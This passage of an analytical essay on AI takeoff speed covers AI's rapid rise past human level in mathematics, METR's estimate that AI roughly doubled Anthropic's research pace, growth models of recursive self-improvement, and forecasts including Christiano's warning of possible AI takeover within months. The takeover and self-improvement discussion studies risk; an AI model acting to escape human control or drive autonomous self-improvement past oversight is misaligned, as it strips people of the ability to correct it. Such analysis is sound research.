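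The most worrying candidate is learning from experience, because an AI that had this skill might use it to acquire the others. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar suggestion about long-term memory and continued learning. Epoch tests for this skill by having models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. In July, Bogaart and colleagues reported little evidence that the models learned from their earlier games. However, GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models are getting better at learning from experience. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, said the model had become more efficient at learning how to explore and solve unfamiliar environments. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because learning the rules of one environment may be easier than drawing lessons from a long series of games.

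### Telling the two apart

The two accounts predict different patterns of improvement. If the remaining weaknesses have separate causes, they should disappear one at a time, as developers work on each. If they have a common cause, one change should improve chart design, experiment design and the scoring of philosophical arguments together, perhaps in a single release. To see which is happening, someone would have to keep testing AI on the same tasks for years, including those it has mastered. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a way to track the automation of AI research, and takes its name from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks.

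There is already some evidence that progress in one area doesn't automatically spread to others. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers, and cautioned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. This fits Ng's account, but the evidence is weak because poor measurement of the other tasks would produce the same pattern.

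A more direct experiment would be to have a person supply only the missing skill. If a few minutes of human criticism made a failing piece of work acceptable, a single weakness would probably account for most of the failure. In February Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on a draft article, over two rounds. New problems appeared as it fixed old ones, and he decided he would rather start again. By November Mollick was getting good results from Fable 5.2 with a few blunt sentences. Two people's experiences with different tasks can't establish a trend, but this is roughly what we would see if models were moving from scattered weaknesses to one main weakness, a failure to notice when work isn't good enough. Epoch's staff-work test can't detect such a change because it allows no human help, but a second version with a fixed amount of feedback could.

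AI research itself is the most important case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's study of Anthropic as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with no observed bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This result fits either account, because the formula above gives a doubling when AI does half the work. We would learn more from watching how the speed changes as people's share of the work shrinks. Outsiders may not be able to watch this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

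### Comparison with a familiar mind

If AI's weaknesses disappear one at a time, people would meet superhuman skills one after another and have time to practice responding to each. Emulation would not offer this practice, because the first successful emulation would bring a complete set of human abilities at once. The practice period lasts ten years in the three-skills example, but it would last three years at the latest pace of software progress, with ten doublings at 3.6 months each.

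Emulations would still be easier to understand than AI built from scratch. Human abilities tend to go together, so we can learn a lot about a person from a few tests. Somebody who can design an experiment on language models will almost certainly notice a problem when a fifth of the runs return nothing. GPT-6 Astra missed this, and its results in mathematics gave no reason to expect that it would. For the same reason, people who spend years working with uneven systems may learn less than they hope about a system that has all the skills together.

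If a bottleneck is holding AI back, the case that emulation would bring a gentler takeoff is stronger. The first AI without a serious weakness would already be far beyond people in most respects, even though AI had passed through every level of each skill, so much of the old worry about a jump would return. An unmodified emulation, even a fast one, would not be a thousand times further ahead of people at one skill than at another.

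But an emulation would start with all the skills it needed, including judgment, so it could take over whole jobs from the first day.

Some dangers don't depend on AI matching people at everything. An AI can break into a computer network without being able to design a good chart, so for people worried about hacking, the relevant milestone is when AI passes human hackers, not when it passes people at every task. An emulation of an ordinary adult wouldn't pose this threat, but an emulation of a professional hacker would, and its owner could run as many copies as the available chips allowed.

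## The speed of progress near and beyond human level in mathematics and AI research

A gentle takeoff needs time and warning as well as small steps between models. Mathematics is the best place to check for the first two, because in one large part of it AI has gone from weak human performance to better than the best people, and most of the stages have public dates.

### From sums to the Riemann hypothesis

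The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition in 2024. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Early in 2026 they began solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. Then a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

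Patel's entry for 2024 is too low if it is meant to describe the best AI of the time. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of that year's six olympiad problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. These were specialized systems that needed people to translate the problems into a formal language, and they took up to three days on some of them. Patel's description does fit general-purpose language models, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* likewise describes high-school mathematics as still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. The best systems improved only from silver to gold between 2024 and 2025, while general-purpose models caught up with the specialized ones.

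| Date | What AI could do |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Language models make mistakes when adding four-digit numbers |
| July 2024 | Specialist systems reach silver-medal standard at the olympiad |
| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard |
| End of 2025 | AI solves problems written to be within reach only of top experts |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture |
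| About 1 August 2026 | OpenAI publishes ten results on long-stalled problems |
| September 2026 | An OpenAI model solves the Navier–Stokes problem |
| October 2026 | OpenAI publishes results on 372 open problems |
| November 2026 | An Anthropic mathematician and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| December 2026 | Claude settles the invariant subspace problem |

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It had been open since 1946, and many mathematicians considered the counterexample AI's most significant result up to then, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. OpenAI chose its next ten problems because none had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that each solution cost less than $2,000, but notes that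 OpenAI did not reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

The Navier–Stokes problem concerns whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars since 2000. Patel, who published on 13 November, dates the solution to about a month earlier. The solution is probably older, because *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), links to a Quanta Magazine story from 8 September about AI solving a Millennium problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded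 linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. On 2 December, the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude, in which Claude gives a counterexample.

The crossing time depends on where we start the clock. Taking the Navier–Stokes solution as the point where AI passed the best humans at proving theorems gives these figures:

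| Starting point | Time to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unreliable addition, mid-2023 | a little over 3 years |
| Silver at the olympiad, July 2024 | 26 months |
| Gold at the olympiad, July 2025 | 14 months |

None of these starting points is quite right. Arithmetic is a poor test of mathematical ability, and an olympiad silver medallist is already far better at mathematics than a typical adult. Starting from weak human performance, AI probably took between two and three and a half years to cross the human range in mathematics, compared with about 49 years in chess. Progress from an olympiad medal to the research frontier was especially fast, since a gifted student normally needs many years to get that far.

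Two or three years gives a government little time to respond. Suppose again that a response takes 24 months to prepare. A government that started preparing when DeepMind announced its silver medal would have finished two months before the Navier–Stokes solution. One that waited for a gold medal would finish in July 2027, ten months after the solution.

People also forecast these steps poorly. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, put the chance of AI winning olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3%. They made that forecast before most of the progress in the table, so it doesn't show that people ignored the warning it gave. But many mathematicians seem to have been unprepared even in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes most of them as shocked and disoriented, even though the intermediate stages had been in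 the news for three years.

### The flood of solutions

The pace is hard to judge from a few famous problems, because a company can choose which successes to publicize. djbinder therefore ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted the ones that people or AI had resolved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

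The ranking has the advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion of a problem's importance, though it measures attention rather than difficulty. Counts of more obscure problems can mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of those solutions were years old and had only just been noticed. A solution to one of the 100 problems that mathematicians discuss most is much less likely to go unnoticed for years.

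The count is also evidence against a common explanation of AI's success, which Patel concedes, that progress has favoured tasks such as finding counterexamples, where a computer can search for a single object and check it. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the share was also about a fifth in OpenAI's October release.

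Models can improve quite smoothly and still produce a flood of solutions like this. People have already solved the problems they could, so an AI solves no open problems until its ability passes the level at which human mathematicians get stuck, however fast it is improving. Once it passes that level, it can solve the whole backlog of problems between that level and its own. The number of solved problems therefore jumps even if the AI's ability doesn't. Some of the flood may also be temporary, since the easier problems in the backlog will already be solved when the next model arrives.

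OpenAI's October results suggest that the backlog is still large. Its model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

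The low cost of the results matters as much as their number. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI could have tried all 4,000 problems for between $400,000 and $4 million. A human mathematician who reached this level could work on only a few problems at a time, whereas the owner of a model that reaches it can run copies in most areas of mathematics within days. This hardware overhang appeared even though no model had skipped the human range.

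Proving theorems is only part of mathematics, though. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Inventing group theory arguably mattered more than settling any one conjecture about groups. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, so very impressive results can't require them. Both points seem right, so the two or three years above are how long AI took to cross the human range at proving theorems. AI may have barely begun to cross the human range at choosing what to study.

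The practical effects have been less dramatic than the results themselves. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of things with them. The pace of practical progress therefore depends partly on how quickly people understand the results. Aaronson added that people could also leave the understanding and the applications to AI, in which case human understanding would no longer limit the pace.

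### Why AI research might go the same way

An AI that was superhuman at AI research could shorten the time AI takes to cross the human range at every remaining skill, because each improvement would help produce the next. Superhuman theorem proving doesn't by itself make AI better at anything else.

Patel argues that AI research suits present models better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, and settling conjectures is only a means to it. AI companies mostly want a recipe that trains a better model, even if nobody can explain why it works, and they can test a recipe by running it. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Many of them had already recognised the value of its main component, attention. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher whom Patel cites, thinks somebody could have combined the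 pieces two years earlier. AI has been doing this kind of persistent search through combinations of known ideas in mathematics.

Mathematics is a limited analogy for AI research because results in AI are harder to check. A computer can check a finished proof in minutes, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a large test can take weeks and a great deal of money. A model with a higher benchmark score may also not be more useful. So the best evidence about the speed of AI research is what has happened inside AI companies.

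### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

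The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

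People outside the company could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could be explained by a single step up, with Claude Mythos, and an unchanged underlying pace. Including the unreleased models rules out that explanation and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

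Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted the evidence for it, saying the information could speed up other developers. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. I give the public benchmark trend more weight than the 80% figure, which is an informed guess by people who saw more than everyone else.

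Other figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings by its own models. At OpenAI, according to Patel, the top 10% of AI users among researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Both figures measure how much the companies use AI, which can increase without speeding up progress.

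Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much the use of coding agents had raised researchers' output. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree.

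### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. She took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Her reasoning starts from the two sources of progress, more training compute and better algorithms. Let compute contribute g_c to the yearly rate of progress and algorithms g_s, so that the total is g_c + g_s. If the total doubles while g_c stays the same, algorithmic progress must rise to

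2(g_c + g_s) − g_c = g_c + 2g_s

This is three times the old g_s if compute and algorithms start out contributing equally, and 2.5 times if compute contributes half as much as algorithms. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling progress would then take nine times the labour, and doubling it would take four times. But researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so she guesses that doubling progress currently takes around ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times. Ten times the labour here is like every researcher doing ten days' work each day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers.

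The same assumptions imply that further acceleration is much harder. Suppose compute and algorithms initially contributed equally to progress, and total progress is to reach four times its old rate. Algorithmic progress must then rise sevenfold, which takes 49 times the original labour. Quadrupling the original speed therefore takes more than five times as much labour as doubling it, even before counting the ideas that researchers have already used up. AI could still supply this labour, because it can grow far faster than a human workforce. But a tenfold gain in labour has so far produced only a twofold gain in progress, in large part because computing power for experiments is scarce.

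### Smooth growth that explodes

Bostrom's growth model shows what happens if the feedback overcomes this resistance. With his 18-month doubling time for outside effort alone, and the clock starting when the system contributes as much as everyone else, the time it takes to become n times as capable is

t = 18 × log₂(2n / (n + 1)) months

| Ability, relative to the start | Months since the start | Length of the latest doubling |
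|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 | 7.5 months |
| 4 times | 12.2 | 4.7 months |
| 8 times | 14.9 | 2.7 months |
| 16 times | 16.4 | 1.5 months |
| 1,000 times | just under 18 | less than a day |

The curve has no breaks, but people outside the developer would see sudden jumps. If the developer released a model every three months, its month 15 release would be about eight times as capable as the starting system, and its month 18 release would be more than a thousand times as capable. No single improvement is large, but many accumulate between releases.

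At the start of the table, progress is twice as fast as it would be without the system's help. METR estimates that AI alone raises Anthropic's pace by a factor of about 1.7, which would put the company a little short of that point. However, the model assumes that improvements get easier as the system gets better, and Cotra's calculation gives reasons to expect them to get harder. If progress stayed at double speed, each doubling would take nine months, and a thousandfold gain would take seven and a half years.

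A single measurement of doubled speed can't distinguish these two futures. After another 7.5 months, progress would be three times the original rate in Bostrom's model and still twice that rate in the steady case. The confidence interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 extends to 2.8, so a second assessment in mid-2027 would have to be considerably more precise to tell the two cases apart.

### Forecasts after the assessment

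Many forecasters moved their dates earlier in November. Christiano's change was the most striking because he had long been the leading advocate of gradual takeoff. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because he had always argued that useful weaker systems would come first, and he had described doubling times that shrank from 12 months to 3.

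The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also moved its forecast to a much earlier date. Its median forecast for when AI will outperform top human experts at all white-collar work is now July 2027. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the project's model and got a much later date by changing one assumption.

| Forecaster | Expectation |
|---|---|
| Christiano | Very rapid progress very soon; AI takeover possible within 6–12 months |
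| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at all white-collar work by July 2027 (median) |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under a 50% chance in 2027 of AI that can take over AI research |
| Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers within months or a couple of years; superintelligence by 2030 |
| ronbodkin | AI better than top experts at all white-collar work in February 2029 |
| Narayanan | No discontinuity even if AI can do every task in most cognitive jobs |

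ronbodkin's change concerns research judgment. In this model, AI first finds improvements in small experiments. Some share of each gain survives in a full-size model, and some share of that is real value instead of a better score on a flawed measure. A company soon learns whether a gain survived at full size, so AI can practise predicting this. It's much harder to learn whether a better score reflects anything people want. The AI Futures Project has AI's research judgment improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for predicting what works at full size, but uses half a standard deviation for judging what is valuable.

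In ronbodkin's model, slowing the improvement of judgment by a factor of six delays the date by only 20 months, because progress elsewhere keeps accelerating. With the faster rate restored, the model gives June 2027, almost the same date as the AI Futures Project. That should worry anyone who is counting on AI's lack of judgment to provide decades of warning, though a model in which judgment hardly improved at all would presumably give a much later date.

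Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts that automating tasks will produce an explosion at all. Responding in September to Anthropic's chart of the work that Claude leads, he argued that many software companies already have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and deliver software only moderately faster. In his view, AI can take over any task people understand well enough to specify, which leaves people the work between those tasks that is essential but hard to formalize. The highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%.

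He also distrusts productivity as a measure of progress. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and researchers who all consult the same few models may end up with similar ideas. Ramez Naam compared METR's time horizons with real work inside OpenAI and Google and found that horizons on the internal work were shorter and grew more slowly, which gives this view some support.

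METR's assessment, published two months after Narayanan's note, is evidence against part of it, because heavy use of AI at Anthropic does seem to have coincided with faster progress. But that progress was measured on well-specified tasks, where Narayanan would expect AI to do best, so the assessment leaves his claim about the remaining human work mostly untested. Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, concludes that their arguments show at most that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale, and that the believers may still be right about the direction.

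Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is worth keeping, because people need enough points of contact with the process to stay in control of it. He would rather regulate fully autonomous self-improvement than limit computing power. Such a rule works only if someone notices when people are dropping out of the process, which is already proving difficult. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. In early November the company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

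## Whether the record of language models holds for other kinds of AI

Other kinds of AI built from scratch might not pass through human level as gradually as language models did. That depends on why language models did so. One possible reason, specific to language models, is that learning from human writing may keep them near human performance. Another is that they improved only as fast as companies could pay for computing power, which would be true of any method that needs a lot of it.

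### Learning from human text

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *On the future of language models* (2023) argues that language models' progress should slow when their output is about as good as the best human work, because they get their abilities by predicting what people write. People who expected AI to shoot past human level had assumed that nothing about that level would slow a machine down. Cotton-Barratt thought it a mistake to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far into the superhuman range. He thought the slowdown made a relatively slow takeoff more likely, perhaps with several years of rapid change before anything more extreme.

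The pull towards human performance follows from the training rule. A model gets the lowest average of −log p when its probabilities match how often people write each continuation. Suppose 70% of writers answer some question correctly and the other 30% all make the same mistake. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has a penalty of 1.39, so training pushes it back towards the human error rate. In practice, a model can be more accurate than the average writer, because the surrounding text often shows whether the author is an expert, and users can ask for an expert's answer. But the model is still trained to predict something a person might have written.

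In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky questions whether human ability is a ceiling for language models. He suggests the internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, then the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply 43 by 47 and write down 2,021. A model predicting the text from left to right is given 2,021 first and has to find the factors, which no person could do if the primes were large enough.

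Cotton-Barratt accepts that prediction is harder than imitation, and that a perfect predictor would need models of people at least as rich as the people themselves. But he notes that real models have limited size, data and computing power. This seems a good answer on the speed of progress. A model that lacks ordinary educated knowledge predicts badly on nearly every page, whereas being unable to factor large numbers hurts it only on rare lists of numbers and their factors. Training should therefore fill in human knowledge first.

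After training language models to predict text, developers added reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, and the models have since passed the best people at proving theorems. Cotton-Barratt had mentioned this route, but he expected progress to slow near human level, and on checkable tasks it sped up. His argument has held up better for work that a program can't check, such as designing evaluations, where METR found that the best models were only around the threshold of being useful.

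These models may still get most of their abilities from human text, as Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and a model trained only on text picks the right step 10% of the time. If reinforcement learning raises that to 95%, the chance of solving the problem rises from one in 10²⁰ to 36%, even though the model could already produce each correct step.

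Experiments have given mixed results on whether reinforcement learning lets language models solve problems they otherwise couldn't. In one that Byrnes cites, models without reinforcement learning could generally solve the same problems as models with it, given about a thousand attempts. Another found problems that the models without it never solved. Byrnes warns that all of this work used older, open models.

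An AI that learns without human examples can cross the human range much faster. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reads a published graph as showing that between hours 15 and 40 of training, one version went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt adds that comparing moments within a single training run can make progress look misleadingly fast, and Go programs as a whole took decades to cross that range.

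If the human-text explanation is right, language models share part of emulation's human anchor. An emulation would copy one person's brain, and a language model learns from what millions of people wrote, so both start from abilities that people already have. The original contrast assumed that only emulation did. A language model's anchor weakens as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which they were already doing in 2024, within two years of ChatGPT's release. An emulation's anchor would hold until somebody found a useful way to edit the brain model, and it might well last longer because such editing would be so hard.

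### Paying for computing power

The spending explanation starts from how much computation it takes to improve a model. In mid-2025 Greenblatt estimated that language models gained about one standard deviation of human performance for every tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. He also estimated that two years of AI progress increased effective compute about 400-fold. Five standard deviations separate an average person from roughly the best in three and a half million. Together, these figures give the following crossing times.

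| Gain per tenfold increase | Increase needed for five standard deviations | Time at 400-fold every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 100,000-fold | 3.8 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 316-fold | 1.9 years |
| 5 standard deviations | 10-fold | 9 months |

Greenblatt thought it possible but unlikely that the gain would rise to four to six standard deviations by the time AI reached human level. If it did, AI might cross the human range in months, or even weeks.

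If each tenfold increase in computation raises ability by one standard deviation, crossing a range of five standard deviations takes 100,000 times the computation. No company could afford that in one step. If its last model cost $100 million to train, the next would cost $10 trillion at the same price. It has to build the models in between, and investors want to see that each one was worth the money before they pay for the next. They also know about the spending before the model exists. This reasoning doesn't depend on training with human text, so progress should be gradual for any method whose results improve steadily with computation and that needs more computing power than anyone has yet bought.

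Some evidence suggests that computing power mattered more than clever ideas. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of research at MIT FutureTech, reports that most of the algorithmic innovations the researchers tested brought small gains that together came to less than tenfold, and that most of the improvement in training efficiency came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale.

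The main example is the transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes imagines that the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A company that adopted it in 2018 and then changed only the size of its models would appear to make another tenfold algorithmic gain over seven years. A single invention can therefore produce gradual progress, because its full benefit arrives only as companies spend more.

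Byrnes estimates that other improvements to the core learning algorithm have added at most about a factor of ten since 2018. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated algorithmic progress at roughly fourfold a year, which would come to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains twice, but says he has no experience training language models himself.

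The spending explanation fits the record better than the human-text explanation, at least for mathematics, where models kept improving past the best humans without an obvious slowdown. But even if spending made progress gradual, a successor to language models may still advance suddenly, because the companies have now built the data centres. Scott Alexander notes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. A laboratory that found a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

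### A cheap method that doesn't imitate people

Neither explanation covers an AI that needs little human text and little computing power, which is what Byrnes expects. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that researchers will eventually find a more brain-like method that produces an AI that does. He thinks this AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly in a single training run. His argument is a more detailed version of the old worry about a missing insight.

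Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they run more or less one learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, so the design can't be too complicated. With that one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with survival on the African savannah. A person can also learn a new trade without anyone having to redesign their brain for it.

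Byrnes also expects the method to need little computing power. He guesses that something like one gaming graphics card could train a human-level version from scratch and run it at human speed. Training would take about a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022, so tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it. Developers would have little need to earn money for more chips, so they might never release an early version.

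Finally, Byrnes thinks very little research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the same gap takes millions of person-years. A language model gets human knowledge easily by imitation and then needs some other way to improve. A brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, did in chess and Go. If it could get that far without imitating people, Byrnes sees no reason it would stop there. And because language models already do so much, nobody would pay attention to the new method until it could do something language models can't, by which time the hard research would be done.

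In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that even a small, constant research effort would produce a fast takeoff, without the AI having to improve itself.

Byrnes therefore accepts much of both explanations for the gradual progress of language models, which are that they imitate people and that they are expensive. But he expects that a successor won't imitate people or be expensive.

### Would the weaker versions be useful?

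Greenblatt objects that somebody would first build an inefficient form of the new method on a much larger computer. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will have used a large cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development either. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing it took many years of research.

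Greenblatt also expects developers to mix the new method with imitation of human data, because that would give them useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because an imitator learns to repeat a puzzling statement where a person would say "huh?" Greenblatt replies that human brains may not learn this way, but engineers can still look for a way to use the data. His argument seems more persuasive, since developers who found even a clumsy way to combine the two would have a product to sell.

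Another commenter argues that an AI with only part of the brain's algorithm should still work, because evolution improves animals by small changes that each have to be useful. If the algorithm contains, say, 20 innovations, an AI with only some of them should still function, perhaps at the level of an unskilled person or at enormous cost. This argument isn't conclusive, because researchers need not discover the parts in the order they evolved. Someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece might get nothing to move until the last piece was in place, even though engineers developed it from cruder engines that worked. Byrnes answers that partial versions would exist but would do nothing that language models couldn't already do.

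The enormous investment in AI is also evidence for a slower takeoff. Greenblatt puts its strength at about 2 to 1, because such investment was to be expected if progress is gradual, while the view that a small team will suddenly build superintelligence implied almost nothing about investment. Someone 90% confident in a sudden takeoff should therefore fall to about 82%, and someone at 50% should fall to 33%. This counts more against Yudkowsky's older position than against Byrnes's, because Byrnes wrote after language models had already attracted huge sums and expects money to keep flowing to them until something else overtakes them.

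Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to an extreme scenario in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress.

Byrnes later used the history of algorithms to support his view. If researchers have found only about a tenfold improvement in the core of language models since 2018, they may get close to a method's limits soon after discovering it. A new method could then advance quickly, without first needing a long series of improvements. Byrnes calls this weak evidence, and it supports him only if the method is cheap. If it isn't, the same history suggests that ability will rise with spending.

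Byrnes's low opinion of language models has held up less well. In 2025 he expected them to remain productivity aids, like search engines, and not to become autonomous researchers. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that can stay unsolved even when solving it would bring a million dollars and lasting fame. An Anthropic mathematician and Claude have since proved it. Valuable ideas can still go undiscovered for a long time, but language models now seem quite likely to help find the next method. Byrnes has said this would not change his picture of what happens afterwards.

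### New methods on old trends

Alexander argues that even people who think language models will fall short should not expect much delay. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted t years a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are sixteen years and about five.

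He also expects the new method to continue the existing trend. He argues that past methods proved useful when an older one could no longer turn more computing power into better results. If language models reach that point, he thinks the laboratories will spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already have, and progress will then resume where it stopped, "going at the same rate".

Training models to reason is a recent test of whether AI progress stays gradual when the method changes. On Epoch's index, reasoning models started at roughly the level earlier models had reached, as Alexander would expect, but they have since improved more than twice as fast as other models.

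All of Alexander's examples come from the same expensive line of research, so they are weak evidence about a cheap method developed outside it. He also thinks the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new methods while scaling still works. That would leave the search to small groups with little money, the groups Byrnes worries about.

### What this means for emulation's advantage

If the human-text explanation is right, emulation should differ little from the language models of a few years ago, since both began with human abilities. The difference should grow each year as reinforcement learning makes up more of the training, and it should be greatest for an AI that learned everything by itself, as AlphaZero did.

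On the spending explanation, how gradually a kind of AI arrives depends on the cost of the method, whether or not it copies a brain. Emulation is gentler only if it is the more expensive route when it arrives. Someone who agrees with Alexander should expect later kinds of AI to be about as gradual as language models, and should give emulation little credit for avoiding a jump. His dates also leave very little time for emulation to arrive first.

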